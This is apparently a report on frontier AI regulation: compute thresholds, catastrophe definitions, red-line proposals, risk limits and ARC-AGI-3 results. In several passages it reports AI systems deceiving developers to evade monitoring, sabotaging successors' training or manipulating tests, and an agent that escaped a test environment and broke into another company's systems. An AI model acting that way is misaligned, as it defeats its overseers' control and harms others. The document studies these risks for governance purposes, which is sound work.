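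Most lawmakers have therefore chosen training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for this choice. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training starts. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to follow them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure of ability, but they think every other measure available before release is worse.

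### How to count training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. For some large language models, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give a simple approximation:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

$C$ is the training compute, $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Backpropagation takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data,

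$$C \approx 6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is slightly above the European Union's threshold and about an eighth of California's. The formula assumes that the model uses all its weights on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so using the total number would give too high a figure for them.

A developer can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In its examples, the Commission rates an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second and assumes it achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would train the model above in about 28 days. Erben and colleagues say the two methods can differ by a factor of two even with honest reporting. They would require both figures from every developer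 and treat a tenfold gap as a sign of false reporting. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations may have used as few as 0.84 × 10²⁵, which is below the European threshold.

Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission wants developers to count all the compute that adds to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the examples are public. It can leave out tests of the finished model and failed experiments that taught the researchers something but didn't improve the model. It can also leave out the training of a larger model whose answers the new one learns from, a technique called distillation. This exemption matters because distillation can give a small model much of a large one's skill, while most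 of the compute behind that skill is left out of the small model's total.

### The laws and orders

The table lists the main thresholds in European and American rules. The European figure comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of July 2026. The others come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Federal Register (2023) and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

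| Rule | Line | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force |
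| New York, RAISE Act | The same compute and revenue figures | Similar to California's | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report its training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | A level of cyber ability, set by classified tests | The developer may give the government early access | In force, voluntary |

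Crossing the European threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it, which is usually before the main training run because companies reserve their chips in advance. The developer can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Later updates by the same developer count as part of the same model.

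The EU also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ operations to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose" and so has to meet basic duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is over the threshold but isn't general-purpose. The Commission's working paper had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure because its earlier examples included small research models that it decided were unrepresentative.

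Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer has to show how it manages that risk, and the simplest way is to sign and follow the EU's code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which applies only to developers of such models, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and to decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. This brings back the kind of capability threshold that the compute figure was meant to avoid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each company chooses how much risk to accept. But because the company must set its limit in advance, it can't quietly raise it when a release is due.

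The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, compared the code with companies' frameworks as of late 2025. Signatories are supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to leave a margin of safety. The institute found that OpenAI had not explained how it chose its own.

California's law has a similar two-stage design. Compute and revenue determine which companies it covers, and each large developer must then publish the capability thresholds it uses and comply with its own framework. The law names no dangerous ability and doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. If a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A rewording such as Anthropic's change to its upper biological threshold would therefore need a public justification, but not approval.

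Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York first defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, and later switched to California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the state also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Revenue is easy to verify, but it has little to do with danger. A start-up that spends billions on training and sells almost nothing would not have to publish a safety framework in either state, even if its model were dangerous.

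The 2023 federal order set a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than the general one, so its drafters recognised that one number couldn't suit every kind of model. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report them, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The order left the Commerce Department to replace these figures with better ones, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his new administration, according to a Mondaq article on the later federal order.

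The June 2026 order uses ability rather than computing power as its threshold, but covers only cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes this as vetting before public release, but trusted partners may get access well before the public does. The order rules out any licensing requirement, although later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

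This order comes closer than the others to measuring what officials worry about. But it lacks the main advantage of a compute threshold, because a developer can't tell from public information whether its next model will qualify, and outsiders can't check the decision.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

The EU's definition of systemic risk, which contains no number, covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. It therefore includes harms, such as large-scale discrimination, that most company frameworks leave out.

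California's definition is much narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
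- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same categories, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives the same figure of 50 people. California's number was a political choice, and an earlier draft, summarised in an analysis for the California State Assembly, set it at 100. Both figures are far below the thousands of casualties OpenAI considers when deciding which abilities to track. A company that considered only harm on OpenAI's scale could overlook an attack that killed 200 people, which would count as a catastrophe in California.

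The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $20 million from each of 100 banks in unconnected thefts, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the limit. The law also excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a model. Applying this exclusion means comparing the model with other sources, as the companies' own uplift tests do.

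Companies can use a harm figure to identify what kind of event to guard against, but nobody can measure it on a model. Someone has to judge whether the event is "foreseeable and material", and the law doesn't specify how probable it must be. People could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of an engineered pandemic is material, since the pandemic would kill so many people but is so unlikely.

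The law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, even if no disaster has happened. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. This is one of the few legal triggers based on what a model does.

### The Seoul commitments and China's frameworks

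Governments have also tried to get companies to set thresholds voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

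In a separate statement from the same summit, 27 countries and the EU named some of the AI abilities that worried them. A system might give terrorists and other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, was one of the first to sign, but the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from it in late 2025. The institute also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed.

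China's binding rules depend on a service's likely effect on society, regardless of the model's size. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and updated a year later, is closer to the Western documents. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people might lose control of advanced systems. The second version proposes grading risks by where a system operates, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. The framework is guidance and has no compute threshold. China's most specific thresholds for catastrophe are still the yellow and red lines proposed by Shanghai AI Laboratory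 and Concordia AI, which have no legal force.

### Proposals to forbid some abilities outright

A company that reaches one of its own thresholds usually has to add safeguards and can then continue. Some scientists want governments to agree on "red lines" that no AI system may cross. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed five of them in Beijing in March 2024. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, were among those who signed. Under their proposal, no AI system should:

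1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
4. be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
5. be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other four lines.

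More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, but the explanation published with it suggests examples. Several resemble those from Beijing, such as bans on self-replication and on help with weapons of mass destruction. Others would forbid systems that people can't shut down after losing control of them, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

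Other examples on the list concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority over nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or letting it pose as a human. A government can forbid these uses as it forbids other conduct, and the AI involved needn't be advanced. A ban on an ability is much harder to enforce, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. They would need either a test that gives warning during training or a limit set well below the forbidden level.

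OpenAI can't rule out that Astra has reached its Critical level of cyber ability. A model at that level would very probably be able to cause serious financial losses by itself, which would cross the fourth Beijing line. OpenAI requires safeguards for this level of ability, while the Beijing proposal would prohibit it.

The first line could also apply to human-like learning. Read literally, it covers a system that keeps adjusting its own weights as it works, with nobody approving each change. The signatories were probably thinking of an AI that designs its successor, but a good continual learner deployed in thousands of jobs might gain new abilities just as surely, though more slowly. The line would hardly restrict such a system if one general approval at release is enough, but it would forbid most of what Patel and Sutskever want to build if every update needs approval.

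### What a compute count misses

Better training methods weaken the link between compute and ability every year. Anthropic's example of a normal year, given earlier, had algorithms getting three times as much out of each operation. If that rate held for three years, a result that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23}$$

in 2026, far below the European line. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A fixed threshold therefore goes wrong in both directions, as it lets through efficient models that would have alarmed the lawmakers who chose it and catches many that are no longer near the frontier.

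The second problem has received more political attention. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. By the following April, tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, and the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

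Erben and colleagues would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This makes sense if regulators have few staff and want to study what is new. If they want to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. Erben and colleagues leave this choice to policymakers because technical facts can't settle it.

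The threshold also leaves out the computation a model does when it is used. Many current models work through a problem in a long passage of text before they answer, and they often do better when that text is longer. Using a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the 200-billion-weight model in the example needs about 4 × 10¹¹ per token. A million tokens of reasoning on one hard problem would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a thirty-millionth of what its training took, and might produce a solution that the model could not have reached in a short answer.

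Learning after release is even harder to account for in a total of training operations. A model that learns by storing notes does no further training, so its total stays the same however much it improves. Updating a model's weights does add to the total, but in small steps. For example, training a model with 150 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. If its developer then trained it on another 5 billion tokens every five hours, the interval at which Cursor updates Composer, each round would add only 4.5 × 10²¹ operations, but the model would cross the threshold after about 222 rounds, or 46 days.

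The Commission expects developers to watch for this by tracking compute throughout a model's life. But a regulator would learn very little from the crossing, because nothing special would happen in the 222nd round. Erben and colleagues note that the duty to notify assumes a developer commits to one large training run. With continuous training there is no such commitment, so they suggest that the duty should begin when a developer adopts a plan that it expects to take the model past the threshold.

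The most serious problem with compute thresholds is that human-like learning would reduce the compute needed for training. Greenblatt's rough estimate for a human lifetime was 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the European threshold and less than a three-hundredth of the American ones. If a developer built a machine that learned as efficiently as a person, it could train the machine for the equivalent of a whole lifetime without crossing any of the general thresholds for dangerous models. Compute thresholds might therefore be least likely to catch the kind of system that Sutskever and Patel consider most powerful.

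### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but argue that regulators only need the threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The AI Act itself describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, in a passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", and using tests for dangerous abilities to decide how strictly to control the most capable systems. With such an easily applied filter, a regulator doesn't have to test thousands of models, and a company can tell in advance whether to expect attention.

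The strength of this defence depends on what happens to models that the filter misses. In the EU, the Commission can still classify a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk. California and New York have no such alternative, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model there, however dangerous it is. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models might one day need further legislation.

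The European route also depends on somebody noticing the model, since a developer whose model falls below the threshold has no duty to report that it might be dangerous. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declare. They meant this mainly to catch false reports, but it could also identify an honest developer that had found a much more efficient learning method.

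## The view that ability alone is the wrong thing to measure

Training compute is a stand-in for ability, and ability is a stand-in for danger. Some critics think the second stand-in is the bigger mistake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend mainly on how people use it, so the arrival of "general intelligence" would not be a turning point. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose deciding how much risk is acceptable and deriving the other limits from that. One can accept either argument and reject the other.

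### Why general intelligence might change little

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, through the same slow process as earlier technologies did. Developers produce a model, companies build products on it, workers learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up only the first step, and the rest may take decades.

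Their follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the bomb affected the war at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI would have neither a clear moment of success nor an immediate effect. In 2025, some commentators considered OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI while others saw only a small improvement, and it made very little practical difference who was right.

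OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which seems to avoid this problem. But Narayanan and Kapoor, like Morris and colleagues, object that economic value depends on what people let a system do. They conclude that no laboratory test of a model could show whether it is an AGI in this sense. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't do everything a medical researcher does unless we let it run large experiments on people.

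Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, the ability to change the environment. A model has the same capability wherever it runs, but it has power only if people give it tools, permissions or staff who follow its instructions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described "powerful AI" as a system that can prove unsolved theorems and write good novels, and that also orders materials and directs experiments. They point out that the second half of this description is about what people allow the system to do. The frozen expert imagined earlier would be equally capable on an isolated computer and in a power station's control room, but far more dangerous in the control room.

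"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that people can keep control of AI systems without first giving them the right values. A later guide to the paper says that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Businesses have good reasons not to use AI they can't supervise, and regulators can add to them where necessary.

The best evidence for slow adoption concerns reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The team tested whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, detects its own failures, and fails in ways that people can repair. Benchmark scores usually don't show these differences. An agent that scores 70% may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may fail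 unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A firm could give the consistent agent the tasks it does well, but would have to check everything the erratic one did.

This explains why a hospital might wait years to automate its records. It is less reassuring about attackers, because a thief can often tolerate an unreliable agent and try again. Slow adoption would also hold back the pooled learning that Patel describes, but one early user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

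### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for automated AI research. They doubt it will lead to runaway progress, but they concede that they could be wrong, that the effects might then be sudden, and that the world needs early warning. They object only to using AGI as the warning, since a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or the reverse.

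In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan kept this exception and argued that even self-improvement would not automatically produce a humanlike mind, a transformed economy or superintelligence. A new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. The claim that an AI "built its successor" could mean either that a program tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked, or that AI had replaced the creativity of every AI researcher in the world.

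In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement and study what slows AI's effects on society. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake of treating capability as though it determined what happens next. They want "resilience", society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, to become central to managing the risks, and see training well-behaved models as only one defence among several.

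The disagreement with the AI companies is therefore narrower than the essays' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their own leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system for capability thresholds. They called these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects, and most companies could agree with that. The two sides still disagree about how much protection the other conditions provide.

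### A limit on risk itself

Koessler and colleagues suggest estimating that protection. Other dangerous industries have for decades used risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules allow no more than one failure per billion flight hours that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two limits like these, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

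An invented example shows how this would work for AI. Suppose 20 groups a year try to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success. The yearly chance that one succeeds is very nearly

$$20 \times 0.01\% = 0.2\%$$

A new model then raises each group's chance to 0.05%, which brings the yearly total to 1%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. If the developer's safeguards stop 90% of the added risk, 0.08 points remain. The table varies the circumstances but keeps the model the same.

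| Circumstances | Added yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 20 groups try, no safeguards | 0.8 points |
| 20 groups try, safeguards stop nine tenths of the added risk | 0.08 points |
| Only 2 groups try, no safeguards | 0.08 points |
| The model also encourages 20 more groups to try, no safeguards | 1.8 points |
| No attacker can get access to the model | 0 |

An ability test would give the same result in every row. If a regulator allowed at most 0.1 points, the developer could release the model with its safeguards but not without them.

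Koessler and colleagues would mainly use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds. In the example, a model without safeguards reaches the limit of 0.1 points when it raises each group's chance from 0.01% to 0.015%. With safeguards that stop nine tenths of the added risk, it reaches the limit at 0.06%. The developer could require those safeguards at 0.015% and stronger ones at 0.06%. Each capability threshold would then have a stated reason, unlike thresholds defined by words such as "meaningful" or "significantly".

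This method also measures different dangers in the same units. Without it, a company may tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons and never notice. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to loosen when a release is due.

Someone still has to decide what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues would count the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the model makes attacks five times as likely to succeed, which raises the yearly risk from 0.2% to 1%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. If the original risk had been 0.002%, the same fivefold rise would have added only 0.008 points.

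The baseline for comparison is harder to choose when several companies have similar models. If each company includes its rivals' expected models in its baseline, they can all justify acting recklessly by saying the others will. The time period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a weapon that takes years to develop.

Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly probability of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the activity. Koessler and colleagues think harms and benefits may need to be weighed separately for AI, because its benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's.

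### A threshold for reliance and access

A developer doesn't need to estimate probabilities to observe some of the conditions that make ability dangerous. Anthropic uses two of these conditions in its threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Misaligned systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. The threshold depends in large part on usage, and the table that lists it is headed "Capability or usage threshold".

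AI systems reach the threshold if people rely on them heavily, they have extensive access to sensitive assets, and they are moderately capable of subterfuge and of pursuing goals by themselves. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It is enough that the systems plausibly could do this if something directed them towards it, deliberately or by accident, even if they have shown no wish to.

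Because the threshold requires only moderate ability, a company could cross it by changing a model's permissions. Suppose a model writes code that an engineer checks before anyone uses it. The company then lets the model approve its own changes to the software that trains the next model. The model's weights and test scores stay the same, but it is closer to the threshold. The company could reverse this by restoring the check, which is much easier than removing an ability. A system that learned on the job might cross the threshold gradually, as its employer came to trust it with more.

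Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. It might later apply to systems in governments. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. At first, that argument can rely mostly on what the models can't do. As they improve, it will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive people. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but can't guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

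"Highly relied on" and "extensive access" are as vague as the wording of most capability thresholds, but they would be easier to make precise. A company can count how many code changes go through without human review, or how many systems an agent has passwords for, but Anthropic's threshold includes no such figures.

### Whether risk estimates can bind anyone

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough, and Koessler and colleagues largely accept it. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events are very unlikely and very severe. The necessary information is also divided, because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers.

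In the earlier example, suppose experts agree only that the model raises each group's chance of success to somewhere between 0.02% and 0.2%. With the same safeguards, the added risk is then between 0.02 and 0.38 percentage points. The limit of 0.1 falls within that range, so the developer could justify either releasing the model or withholding it. The developer also has a commercial interest in the lower figure.

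One remedy is to split the estimate among outside experts. For a biological attack, different experts could judge how much a model helps with conceiving the attack, acquiring the material, producing it in quantity, formulating it and releasing it. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the combined estimate, but that estimate can still be wrong, because errors multiply along with the figures. If all five figures were half what they should be, the combined estimate would be 1/32 of the correct value.

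Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Capability thresholds would remain the main trigger for safeguards, much as they are in the European code of practice.

Few companies have gone even this far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without giving criteria for them. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests. But a company that states no limit still implies one through the safeguards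 it chooses, and outsiders can't see when that limit changes. Uncertain risk estimates don't justify leaving the limit unstated, though they are a good reason not to apply it automatically.

### Whether harm in use would come too late

Narayanan and Kapoor face a different objection. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries became safer largely by learning from accidents, which may not work if the first accident is an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends on people having time to notice smaller harms and respond, although they don't propose waiting for a disaster, and resilience partly means preparing for one. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

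Their guide also says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". That is true only if deployment includes the developer's own use and testing. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The case supports the guide's point that the environment matters, because the same agent would not have done this damage in a secure environment. It also weakens the distinction between capability and power, because the agent used its ability to get access that nobody had decided to give it. A more able model's power therefore depends less on what people have chosen to allow.

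## Whether AI systems now learn as people do

Patel and Sutskever's warning is urgent only if machines are close to learning as people do. Learning like a person involves at least three abilities: picking up an unfamiliar task quickly, needing little data overall, and retaining what has been learned. A system can have one of these without the others, and the evidence from 2026 differs greatly among them.

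### Games without instructions

The best-known test of how quickly a system picks up something new is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to test machines against his definition of intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experimenting. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge gained from reading would help little. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder, and they are deliberately different to keep developers from preparing a model by training it on imitations of the public ones.

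*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes testing candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, about ten per game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level, and this is all it means by the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. Even on the public games, which are easier, only 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reached the end.

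Finishing isn't enough for a high score, because the test measures how much trial and error a player needs. The score for each level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a typical successful person took and $a$ is the number the AI system took. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%. At 50 actions it would get 4%, and at that point ARC Prize ends the attempt. A system can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the human figure, but its total for a game can't exceed 100%. Later levels also count for more, so the last of five is worth a third of the game.

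eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* mentions a critic who argued that ARC Prize had designed this method to produce low scores. Squaring does exaggerate the gap, since a system that solved every level with three times as many actions as a person would score only 11%.

ARC Prize has also changed the human standard. It first compared systems with the second-best player on each level, which gave one lucky run too much weight, and then switched to the median player. Its April paper and its September report on GPT-6 Astra both take the median only from people who completed the level, so the many who gave up don't lower the standard. According to ARC Prize, the change raised scores by about half a percentage point, so it can't explain what happened next.

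| Model | Score in the standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first four scores date from March 2026 and the last from September.

The early models were slow, and they also misunderstood the games. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones described in their training data, such as Tetris and Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what a click did. Because the theory happened to work there, Opus applied it with more confidence on the second level and never recovered.

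Astra, by contrast, invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves should come next. In its best set-up, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models generally play about as efficiently as people when they infer the rules correctly, and make no progress when they don't. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

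### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes from one move to the next. A player who completed four of the five levels in every game at human speed would score slightly higher. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI offers to any developer.

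OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure. Many reports then compared it with the 7.8% that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this by comparing 62.7% with 7.8%, which is the fair comparison and still shows an enormous improvement.

Astra's weights were the same in both runs, so the gap comes mainly from how the surrounding software handled its memory. The results at different reasoning settings support this. In the standard set-up, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. When the software preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". This is probably because Astra kept losing conclusions it had already reached in the standard set-up, and had to use effort and moves to reach them again.

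People disagree about which AI score to compare with human scores. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. But the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so in this respect the other set-up is closer to the conditions they played under.

Chollet has good reason to distrust special software. As eWeek summarises it, when people build elaborate support around a model, the intelligence may be theirs rather than the model's. This happened in ARC Prize's early trials, where a program that researchers had developed on a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A general feature that lets a model keep its own reasoning is different because it contains no hints about the games. The 99.9% score is therefore a fair measure of how quickly the whole system learns,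 which is what Burnell and colleagues would want to know, although it overstates what the model can do with only its own notes. Astra may not be unique, since TNW reports that Nvidia software enabled Opus 5 to clear every level.

The better run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the other, or about $342 for each of the 55 private games in this part of the test. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. If they succeeded as often as people did on the public games, a human solution cost about $35, a tenth as much. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of the brain's work costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra needs fewer moves than a person but does far more computation for each one.

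### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general intelligence

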